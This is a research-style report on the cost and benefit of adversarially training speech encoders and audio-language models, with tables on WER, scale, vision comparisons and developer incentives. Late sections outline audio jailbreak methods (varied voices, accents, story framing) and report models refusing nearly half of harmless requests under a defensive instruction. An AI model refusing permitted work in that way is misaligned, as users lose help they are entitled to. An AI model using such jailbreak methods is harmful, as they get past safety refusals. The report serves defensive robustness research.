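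Adversarial training of the Qwen3-Omni encoder would not be held back by a lack of transcripts. Most of its training data already had machine-made transcripts, which a transcription loss could reuse, and the method of Mousavi and colleagues needs none. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives 40 million hours of training audio and 6.25 vectors per second for the next version, which is twice the audio at half the rate. If computing time depends mainly on the number of vectors, these estimates would stay about the same.

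## Whether the costs shrink with scale

Developers can scale up a speech encoder by adding parameters, pretraining it on more audio, using more audio for adversarial training, or running the adversarial training for longer. Speech researchers have tested only the last of these separately from the others, and it barely reduced the loss of clean accuracy. In vision, encoders adversarially trained on billions of images lose little clean accuracy, although none of the comparisons is fully matched.

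Scale can improve both adversarially trained and ordinary models, so the gap in clean performance between them shrinks only if the adversarially trained model gains more. If a large adversarially trained model matches a small ordinary one, that doesn't show that the gap has closed, because a large ordinary model might be better still.

Adversarial training can also raise WER by fewer percentage points in larger models because they make fewer errors to begin with. Suppose it always increases errors by 24%, the standard method's average across three languages. A WER of 16% then rises by 3.8 points, and a WER of 2% rises by half a point. The smaller rise leaves fewer added errors for people who correct transcripts, but it doesn't mean that large models tolerate adversarial training better.

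### Four models in three sizes

Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned models with about 300 million to about a billion parameters. The table averages the models' results over Polish, Portuguese and Arabic.

| Model | Parameters | Clean WER, ordinary fine-tuning | Points added, standard adversarial | Relative increase, standard adversarial | Points added, TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.3 billion | 18.3 | 5.7 | 31% | 4.1 |
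| Mid-sized Whisper | 0.8 billion | 15.6 | 3.4 | 22% | 2.2 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 0.8 billion | 15.7 | 1.8 | 11% | 1.2 |
| MMS | 1 billion | 15.9 | 4.6 | 29% | 2.6 |

The smallest model, wav2vec 2.0, lost the most overall, but the largest, MMS, came next and lost more in Arabic (6.3 points against 5.3). The two Whisper models have about the same number of parameters and almost the same WER after ordinary fine-tuning, so total size can't explain why the mid-sized one lost nearly twice as much.

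Encoder size doesn't explain the pattern either. MMS is nearly all encoder, yet it lost 4.6 points. The turbo model lost less than the mid-sized Whisper and has an encoder about twice as big, since OpenAI made it from a large Whisper by removing most of the decoder. But that large Whisper was also trained on far more audio than the mid-sized one, which could explain the smaller loss just as well.

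Wav2vec 2.0 and MMS are the closest match in design, since both read the raw waveform and use CTC. MMS is more than three times as large and lost 1.1 points less on average, but its pretraining covered far more languages, so size may not explain the difference. Across all the models, the number of points lost did not fall steadily as size increased. Even if it had, there are only three distinct sizes, so that pattern would appear by chance one time in six.

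The turbo model's result is still encouraging because the model lost little clean accuracy even though adversarial training made it more robust to transferred attacks. Its WER under these attacks fell from 83% to 43%, while the mid-sized Whisper's fell from 93% to 48%.

Other speech experiments provide little evidence about the effect of scale. The three encoders that Mousavi and colleagues hardened are all about the same size, and Alexos and colleagues varied the size of the language model rather than the encoder.

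### More speech, or more passes over it

Larger transcription models are less vulnerable to attack, even without a defence. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran white-box attacks on all five sizes of the original multilingual Whisper, using 75 LibriSpeech recordings and 200 gradient steps for each. The table gives word error rates.

| Whisper size | Parameters | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Attacked, 35 dB |
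|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 5.8 | 93.2 | 103 |
| Base | 74 million | 3.4 | 77.9 | 90.3 |
| Small | 244 million | 2.0 | 52.0 | 75.4 |
| Medium | 769 million | 1.5 | 36.5 | 49.5 |
| Large | 1,550 million | 1.6 | 32.6 | 45.3 |

If a large model is less sensitive to begin with, adversarial training may need to change it less and so do less damage. Nobody has tested this. The large model still needs a defence, because a transcript with 45 errors per hundred words is useless.

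Pretraining data seems to matter less than size for resistance to attack. Olivier and Raj also attacked a 165-million-parameter transcriber trained only on LibriSpeech. Its WER under attack was 75.9%, almost the same as that of the small Whisper, which was trained on about 680,000 hours of speech. In white noise, the small Whisper had a much lower WER, 52.0% against 89.1%. The extra data made it more robust to random noise but not to computed perturbations.

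More data for ordinary fine-tuning has a similarly small effect on robustness. When Nafez and colleagues went from 30 to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, clean WER fell steadily, but WER under transferred attack fell by only about one point with each doubling and stayed near 82%. They didn't test adversarially trained models, so the experiment doesn't show whether more data would reduce how much adversarial training raises clean WER.

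Longer adversarial training helps slightly, but not enough to match ordinary fine-tuning on clean speech. Doubling the standard method's epochs lowered Whisper's WER in Polish by only 0.4 points on clean speech and 2.5 points under attack. If every further doubling also lowered clean WER by 0.4 points, Whisper would need more than a thousand epochs to match ordinary fine-tuning, which took four. It would probably overfit the 30 hours of speech long before that.

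Image classifiers also gain slowly from longer training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), training one small network for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised its robust accuracy from 47.5% to 49.5%.

### Scaling laws for small images

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how performance changes with the size of the model and the amount of data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such laws to adversarially trained classifiers with 6 to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has far too few images for this, so they trained on 5 to 100 million artificial ones. For perfectly realistic images, their main formula is

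$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the artificial images are. $L$ combines the losses on clean and attacked images, so the formula doesn't separately predict how much adversarial training worsens results on clean images.

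The best network that the group trained reached 93.7% on clean images and 73.7% under attacks of up to 8 brightness levels. In 2018, adversarial training at the same limit lowered the clean accuracy of Tsipras and colleagues' network by 12.6 points. The best ordinary networks now score almost 100%, so the loss has fallen to about six points, partly because of better training methods. But the ratio of the robust network's errors to the ordinary network's has grown, from 2.6 in 2018 to at least six in 2024, when compared with an ordinary network that gets 99% right.

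Extra parameters helped only when there was enough data to match. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with realistic images, model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Following that rule, they trained a network of 79 million parameters that beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, using the same training compute.

They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that even matching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Part of that limit comes from the attack, which can alter an image so much that it no longer clearly shows the labelled object. Three members of the group and GPT-4 judged that this had happened in 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that the best network misclassified.

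Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, fitted scaling laws and found that extra compute improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. If that also holds for accuracy on clean inputs, using more compute for both kinds of training would widen the accuracy gap between them.

### Adversarial training on billions of images

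The results for large encoders are more encouraging. FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues' method for CLIP's image encoder, trains for two epochs on ImageNet, which takes about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained an encoder adversarially from the start, on about 5.8 billion samples of captioned web images. To limit the compute, they began with small images and two attack steps and ended with larger images and four steps.

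The ΔCLIP encoder classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary CLIP that takes images of the same size. Under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels, ΔCLIP scored 60.0%, a FARE encoder 35.4% and the ordinary CLIP zero. FARE lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points on ImageNet, which it was trained on, but by 25 points on ObjectNet, another set of object photographs. ΔCLIP scored 8.4 points below the ordinary CLIP on ObjectNet.

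Wang, Xie and colleagues describe the loss on clean data as little or none, but their comparison favours ΔCLIP, which is about twice the size of the ordinary CLIP and was trained on a different, larger set of images with partly machine-written captions. ΔCLIP beat the ordinary CLIP by 12 points at recognising car models, a gain that adversarial training is unlikely to explain. ΔCLIP would probably show a larger loss if compared with an ordinary encoder of the same size trained on the same data.

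A better-matched result from the same experiments shows that stronger protection still lowers scores on unattacked images at this scale. The group put ΔCLIP into LLaVA and then trained the whole system adversarially. Without that last step, LLaVA averaged 79.4 on two captioning and two question-answering tests. With training attacks of up to 4 brightness levels it averaged 77.9, and with attacks of up to 8 it averaged 70.6. When the test images were attacked by up to 8 levels, the average was 45.0 without the last step, 47.6 with the weaker training attacks and 50.3 with the stronger ones.

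Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) come closer to a fair comparison of encoders in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They trained a new LLaVA around each of several encoders from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). In the table, L encoders are the same size as the ordinary CLIP and H encoders are about twice as large. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. TextVQA consists of questions about writing in images. The attacks change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

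| Encoder size | Data for adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | None (ordinary CLIP) | 100.3 | 1.1 | 42.9 | 0 |
| L | ImageNet (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
| L | Captioned web images | 96.1 | 41.6 | 39.0 | 16.4 |
| H | Captioned web images | 100.0 | 44.2 | 42.3 | 17.8 |
| H | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 21.0 | 8.1 |

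The encoder trained on web images, which is the same size as CLIP, lost 4.2 points on captions, a third of what FARE lost, and was much harder to attack. It averaged 51.9% over four question-answering tests, compared with 54.5% for CLIP. The H encoder almost matched an ordinary encoder half its size on captions and TextVQA. Malik and colleagues didn't test an ordinary H encoder, so the loss from adversarial training at that size is unknown.

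The two H encoders show most clearly how much the data matters. They are the same size and had the same kind of adversarial pretraining, but one then had further adversarial training on ImageNet's labels. This narrow final stage undid much of what large-scale training had achieved. It halved the encoder's TextVQA score, lowered its caption score by 17 points and made it easier to attack. A still larger encoder with the same final stage scored only 85.7 on captions.

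Even a small amount of varied data may help. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP with the same kind of loss used in its pretraining. Fine-tuning on ImageNet with this loss improved neither robustness nor clean accuracy, but fine-tuning on web images with their own captions gave significantly more robustness than earlier methods. In a preliminary test on a second CLIP model, fine-tuning on only 100,000 image-caption pairs also beat the earlier methods.

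### From images to speech

Speech researchers have done adversarial training on a far smaller scale than vision researchers. Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of audio, while Nafez and colleagues made four passes over 30 hours, less than 0.02% as much. Their recordings were also all read sentences. If speech behaves like vision, much of the reported loss in performance on clean audio could come from training on too few recordings with too little variety. A result from ordinary fine-tuning of Kimi-Audio is consistent with this, since adding general audio prevented nearly all the damage from training on one kind of conversation.

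TextVQA is probably the best guide to transcription among the image tests, because reading a sign, like telling similar words apart, depends on small details. FARE lowered the TextVQA score by 28% and the score on a test of general knowledge about images by only 7%. Web-scale training at the same encoder size reduced these losses to 9% and 4%, so the task that depends more on detail benefited more from broader training.

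The robustness figures are harder to apply to speech, because a transcriber has to get every word right, whereas CLIP learned only to match whole images with captions. The ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues predict may matter less for speech, because recordings perturbed at 27 dB stay almost fully intelligible by automatic measures. But a perturbation computed against a very robust transcriber might change what people hear, as some of the perturbed images changed what people saw.

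The order of training may matter for audio-language models too, and developers who want a robust one may have to harden the encoder before training the rest of the system. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA adversarially around an ordinary CLIP, its clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it still scored zero under the strongest attack. When they started from the robust L encoder, the same training lowered the clean score from 96.1 to 92.1 and raised the attacked score from 41.6 to 43.5. Wang, Xie and colleagues also saw LLaVA collapse when they started from an ordinary CLIP. The model that Alexos and colleagues trained from an ordinary encoder didn't collapse this way, but they tested it on only 66 questions.

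### An experiment with one family of encoders

The five original multilingual Whisper models are well suited to a direct test of the effect of scale because they share a design and a training set, and the largest has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. The test would fine-tune each size with and without adversarial training, on the same recordings and for the same number of updates, with the learning rate tuned separately for each size.

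The larger models are less vulnerable from the start, so training every model with the same perturbation limit doesn't make the comparison fair. It would be better to train each size at several limits, such as 22, 27 and 32 dB, and measure both clean WER and WER under a white-box attack. The rise in clean WER could then be compared between models that are equally robust. Reporting that rise both in percentage points and as a percentage of the baseline WER would show whether large models really lose less accuracy or just make fewer errors to begin with.

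Repeating all the experiments with 30 and 300 hours of speech, while keeping the number of updates fixed, would separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. A third set of recordings, with music, street sounds and many kinds of speech, would test whether variety in the recordings matters as much as it does in vision. Training each version three times would show how much of any trend is due to chance.

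Without the third set, the whole design would take about 760 hours, or about a month, on one RTX 4090, the card Nafez and colleagues used. This assumes that training time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest Whisper would need a card with more memory, and testing the models under attack would take additional time.

The design can't show the effect of pretraining data, because all five models were trained on the same audio. Whisper's English-only versions, which were trained on 438,000 hours instead of about 680,000, allow a small comparison at four of the sizes. A larger comparison would require pretraining new encoders, and the closest equivalent to the vision experiments would be pretraining an encoder adversarially from the start.

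## Whether developers of open audio-language models would accept the costs

Adversarial training usually adds one to four percentage points to a current transcription model's word error rate. On the main public leaderboard for transcription, one extra point would drop the leading model out of the top ten. An open model would get only partial protection in return, because attackers could download the hardened weights too. Developers would probably not use adversarial training in their main releases, but they might accept the higher error rate in a separate robust version.

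### What one point is worth

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of transcribers on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, by average WER over eight English test sets, which include audiobooks, podcasts, parliamentary speeches and meetings. In late March 2026 the ranking covered 86 systems from 26 organisations. The top model had a WER of 5.42%, the second was 0.05 points behind, and the tenth had 6.05%. Six of the top ten used a language model as their text decoder.

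The table projects what would happen to some of the open models if adversarial training increased their errors by 15%, as TransferBreaker did on average, or by 24%, as the standard method did.

| Model | WER, March 2026 | After a 15% increase | After a 24% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42 | 6.23 | 6.72 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | 5.52 | 6.35 | 6.84 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63 | 6.47 | 6.98 |
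| Qwen3 ASR 1.7B | 5.76 | 6.62 | 7.14 |
| Microsoft Phi 4 Multimodal | 6.02 | 6.92 | 7.46 |
| Mistral Voxtral Small 24B | 6.62 | 7.61 | 8.21 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44 | 8.56 | 9.23 |

Even the smaller increase would drop Cohere's model from first place to outside the top ten, and the larger one would put it behind the current Voxtral Small. The percentages come from Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, but Whisper-small lost about as much in English. These percentages may be too high for the leaderboard's harder recordings, since robust models lost less on noisy speech and sometimes did better than ordinary ones.

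Developers advertise much smaller differences than these. IBM's *Granite Speech* page presents one of the company's 4.1 models as first on the leaderboard for accuracy. Ollama, which distributes software for running models locally, gives that model's average WER as 5.33%, 0.09 points below that of the leader in March. In July, NVIDIA's *What is the single most accurate open-source speech recognition model available* (2026) recommended the company's own Canary Qwen, which has a WER of 5.63%, although three open models from Cohere and IBM had already achieved lower WERs.

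The Open ASR Leaderboard attracts enough attention to influence how developers train their models. Appen (2026), a data company, reports more than 710,000 visits since September 2023. It says developers can game the results by training on the public test sets or on data chosen to resemble them. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) introduced private test sets to discourage this, but the headline average still uses only the public ones.

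Competition in audio understanding can be similarly close. Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorPrompt*, tested three open audio-language models on 640 questions from MMAU. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 75.5% correctly, Qwen3-Omni 74.8% and Qwen2.5-Omni 73.4%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on spoken keywords, commands, speakers and emotions by one to three points in its mildest effective version, and often lowered accuracy on environmental sounds by more. If a finished audio-language model lost as much, the order of these three could easily change.

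What these companies advertise suggests that they would reject a robust encoder because of its ranking, though none of them has said so in the material cited here. A company that promotes a lead of a tenth of a point seems unlikely to give up a full point in the model it enters.

### Accuracy that developers already give up

Developers accept higher error rates in exchange for features that customers want. When NVIDIA extended its Parakeet TDT 0.6B model from English to 25 languages, the model's English WER rose from 6.05% to 6.32%, and when it extended Canary 1B from 4 languages to 25, the rate rose from 6.50% to 7.15%. Srivastav and colleagues attribute both increases to the broader language coverage.

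IBM also accepted a higher error rate in exchange for speaker labels and timestamps. The model card for *granite speech 4.1 2b plus* lists an average WER of 5.71%, which is 0.38 points above the standard version. The increase can be larger when the benefit is speed. NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B transcribes about six and a half times as fast as Canary Qwen, but its WER is 7.40%, which is 1.8 points higher.

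A one-point loss is therefore within the range that developers tolerate. But customers can immediately see the benefit of more languages or faster transcription, while a robust encoder looks like a slightly worse transcriber until someone attacks it. The leaderboard reports WER and speed, but not performance under attack. Replicate's *granite speech 4.1 2b* page describes IBM's evaluations of the standard Granite model as covering transcription, translation and the use of keyword lists. None of these measures would show the benefit of training against perturbations.

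One group of developers, Peri and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, avoided adversarial training, citing the computation it would take for a large language model. That objection is much weaker for an encoder alone, and the group later trained a complete system adversarially.

Vision researchers have put robust encoders into both existing and newly trained versions of LLaVA. These research experiments are evidence that the replacement is practical, but not that companies want it. The loss of accuracy also remains large in the most studied cases. Nafez and colleagues cite clean accuracies of 87.8% for the best ordinary ImageNet classifiers and 77.0% for the best robust ones, whose accuracy falls to 57.7% under attack.

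### How much protection an open release would get

TransferBreaker works best when a company keeps its fine-tuned model private, and a developer who publishes the weights loses that advantage. Nafez and colleagues measured the loss by attacking TransferBreaker models at four levels of attacker knowledge. The table gives WER under attack.

| What the attacker has | Whisper, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
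|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public model before fine-tuning | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| A copy trained with the same method on other recordings | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| A copy trained with the same method on the same recordings | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| The robust model's own weights | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

The last row applies to an open release used without further training. On Polish, the robust Whisper's word error rate (WER) rises from 12% on clean speech to more than 57% under attack. Standard adversarial fine-tuning is no better, at 57.0%. Olivier and Raj consider a WER of 45% unsatisfactory for video captions, so an attacker with the weights can still make the transcript too inaccurate for that purpose.

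Adversarial training does reduce the damage. Without it, these four models had error rates of 84% to 110% even under weaker attacks computed on the public model. A search tool might still find some of the important words in a transcript with 57 errors per hundred words, but it would miss many others. That error rate is for perturbations of the kind used in training. Liao and colleagues found that training on perturbed waveforms gives little protection against attacks that alter the sound through another representation.

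The computation needed for an attack isn't much of a deterrent. Olivier and Raj's 200-step attack on an undefended mid-sized Whisper took about two minutes per recording on one data-centre processor. Making the model output a chosen sentence took about 25 minutes. These attacks would be too slow to disrupt a live conversation, but an attacker could still alter a recording before uploading it.

### Defences that leave the encoder alone

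Developers could instead add a defence around an existing model and keep its published accuracy. The table compares how several of these defences affect ordinary transcription. The English tests use clear audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. Ranges cover different settings of the same defence.

| Defence | Model and language | WER without it | WER with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching in the encoder | Qwen2-Audio, English | 2.64 | 2.86 |
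| Activation patching in the language model | Qwen2-Audio, English | 2.64 | 3.15–3.66 |
| Denoising | Qwen2-Audio, English | 2.64 | 3.40 |
| Added white noise | Qwen2-Audio, English | 2.64 | 7.25–27.88 |
| Randomised smoothing | Whisper base, English | 3.4 | 9.6–18.9 |
| Diffusion purification | Mid-sized Whisper, Polish | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| TransferBreaker | Mid-sized Whisper, Polish | 9.6 | 12.0 |

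To use activation patching, the defence proposed in *Spirit*, a developer first compares the model's internal activity on clean and perturbed versions of the same recordings and picks the neurons whose outputs change most. When a new recording arrives, the system replaces those neurons' outputs with the ones they produce for a clean version. A real service has no clean version, so it has to use a denoised copy instead. The defence triples the computation for every request, whereas adversarial training adds none after training.

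Patching also harms transcription about as much as adversarial training does. When *Spirit* patched 5% of the neurons in the language model, WER rose by 19% on clear recordings and 12% on harder ones. Patching the encoder instead raised WER by 8% on clear recordings and 19% on harder ones. Adversarial training raised Whisper-small's WER by 20% to 23% on English audiobooks. But patching the language model preserved other abilities well. Scores for open-ended answers about audio stayed at 6.8 out of 10, and accuracy at recognizing emotions rose from 54.6% to 56.1%.

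The protection is less certain than these costs. *Spirit* measured safety by patching with the original clean recordings but measured accuracy by patching with denoised ones, so the safety results don't apply directly to the denoised version, which is the one a company could use. The paper also tested the defense against attacks computed beforehand, and an attacker who took the patching into account might do better. The denoiser alone blocked 99.2% of the attacks, while the undefended model blocked 20.5%, though the test counted an irrelevant answer as safe.

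White noise reduced performance much less in one experiment than in another. Peri and colleagues cut the success rate of white-box jailbreaks from more than 90% to at most 8.1% by adding noise at 24 to 60 dB, with little effect on how helpful the answers were. In *Spirit*, even the quietest noise nearly tripled WER on clear speech, but it was probably much louder than the noise Peri and colleagues used. Quiet noise can be enough against jailbreaks because the perturbations are also very quiet. Peri and colleagues also found that an attacker who knew about the noise could get past it, although less often and only with a more audible perturbation.

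Stopping transcription attacks takes louder noise. Olivier and Raj applied randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to each recording before transcription, to the base-sized Whisper. It cut WER under a 35 dB attack from 90.3% to 35.6% but nearly tripled clean WER, from 3.4% to 9.6%. That is a far larger loss on ordinary speech than adversarial training caused in any of the transcription experiments. A louder setting was worse on both measures, with a WER of 37.6% under attack and 18.9% on clean speech.

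Diffusion purification, which rebuilds each recording with a generative model, does even worse. In Portuguese, the mid-sized Whisper had a clean WER of 29.4% with diffusion purification and 15.1% with TransferBreaker. Under attack, the figures were 54.4% and 21.7%. Adversarial training is therefore one of the less damaging defences against transcription attacks.

AnchorPrompt is attractive to developers because it can improve accuracy on clean recordings. It freezes the whole audio-language model and adds eight trainable vectors between the audio and the question. Training adjusts these vectors so that the model gives the same answer for a disturbed recording as it gave for the clean one. If the recording is silent or buried in noise, the vectors are trained to make the model respond that it can't determine the answer. Training took less than nine hours for each of three models. Accuracy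 on clean recordings rose in six of nine combinations of model and benchmark and fell by at most 1.2 points in the others.

Some of that improvement has little to do with robustness. Qwen2.5-Omni declined to answer 16% of the clean questions on one benchmark, and the new vectors stopped it from declining. The researchers also trained the vectors on other questions from the same benchmarks. More importantly, the attacks they tested were misleading sentences, either spoken in the recording or added to the written question. A computed perturbation changes the encoder's output, and eight fixed vectors after the encoder may not be able to undo that.

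Guard models, which check a request before the main model answers it, are another common choice. The Hugging Face page for IBM's *Granite 4.0 1B Speech* recommends using the model with a guard, Granite Guardian, in products that need more protection. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a different guard and a defensive instruction on ten open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

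| Defence | Harmless requests refused | Attack success, average of five attacks | Attack success, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 28.0% | 45.8% |
| Guard model | 30.7% | 19.0% | 44.1% |
| Defensive instruction | 46.1% | 7.7% | 9.8% |

The instruction worked much better than the guard, but with it the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Users of an assistant would notice that more than one or two extra errors per hundred words. However, the guard and the instruction don't affect published WER, and a customer can turn them off, so developers may accept them more readily even when they do more harm to ordinary use.

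The attacks in this test, none of which used gradients, also weaken the case for adversarially training the encoder to prevent jailbreaks. The strongest attack tried the same request in different voices, accents, languages and emotions until one worked, and the next strongest put the request inside a story. An encoder trained to preserve its response to clean speech should still pass a clearly spoken story to the language model. Adversarial training would block one kind of attack, but easier ones would still work.

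### Who supplies the audio

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't need these attacks, because they can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing or replace a robust encoder with the original. Developers would have little reason to accept a higher error rate if adversarial training were mainly meant to control what these users do.

Companies also use these models on recordings made by strangers. Olivier and Raj give the example of a platform that transcribes uploads to find hateful speech. An uploader could perturb a recording so that the filter misses it, or make the filter flag a harmless one. If someone uses Whisper to turn recordings into training text for other models, an attacker could also corrupt that text. Nafez and colleagues add the examples of keyword search, audit logs and checks that staff are following the rules. In these cases, the attacker can study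 the public weights but can't change the copy that the company is running, so a robust encoder could help.

An attacker may not need to compute a new perturbation for each recording. Olivier and Raj trained a single quiet perturbation on 70 sentences to make the mid-sized Whisper model misidentify the language being spoken. Adding it to other recordings raised WER by 20% to 40%, apparently in percentage points, in all the languages tested. It did less damage than a perturbation made for one recording, but anyone could reuse it without a powerful processor.

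A weakness in a public encoder also affects companies that build on it without releasing their own models. In March, 32% of the open models on the leaderboard used Whisper-based encoders. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves such models vulnerable to attacks computed on the original public encoder. If one developer hardened a widely used encoder, all the products built on it might benefit.

That benefit would go mostly to companies that process strangers' recordings, while the developer would pay for the training and publish a higher error rate. This is again an inference about incentives, but it would explain why a developer might not want to make a change that is worthwhile for the group as a whole.

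It's also uncertain how much of a hardened encoder's robustness would carry over to models built on it. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues kept their hardened encoders frozen when they trained new classifiers, and much of the robustness survived. Many transcribers change the encoder's weights during fine-tuning, which could undo the effect of adversarial training. Nafez and colleagues didn't test this, because they started from ordinary public models and did the adversarial training during fine-tuning. A useful experiment would be to fine-tune a robust public encoder normally, then attack the result using the encoder's public weights.

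### A separate robust version

A developer could avoid most of the commercial loss by publishing two versions. The standard version would keep its place on the leaderboard, and customers who process untrusted recordings could choose the robust one. IBM already offers three versions of Granite Speech 4.1, one for general use, one for speaker labels and timestamps, and one for speed. A developer could more easily add a robust version with a WER one point higher to such a range than replace the main model with it.

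The developer of an audio-language model might also have to retrain the adapter, and possibly the language model, to suit the robust encoder. The adversarial training and the safety tests would need repeating whenever the standard encoder changed.

Publishing the training method might protect customers better than publishing only the robust weights. A company that ran the training on its own recordings and kept the resulting weights private would force attackers to work from an imperfect copy. Attacks made from such a copy raised the Polish Whisper's WER to 44.1%, instead of 57.5%. Companies that use the published weights unchanged would not get this advantage.

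The leaderboard could also report robustness without changing its main ranking. Hugging Face already lets visitors include the private test sets in the average or leave them out. A set of recordings perturbed in advance using several public encoders would run like any other test set, even on closed systems that don't reveal their gradients. It would measure only resistance to transferred attacks, so a good score could give customers too much confidence. Developers might also train on perturbations from the same encoders. But without a public measure of robustness, a company choosing between two versions of a model would see the robust one's higher error rate and have no comparable figure for the added robustness.
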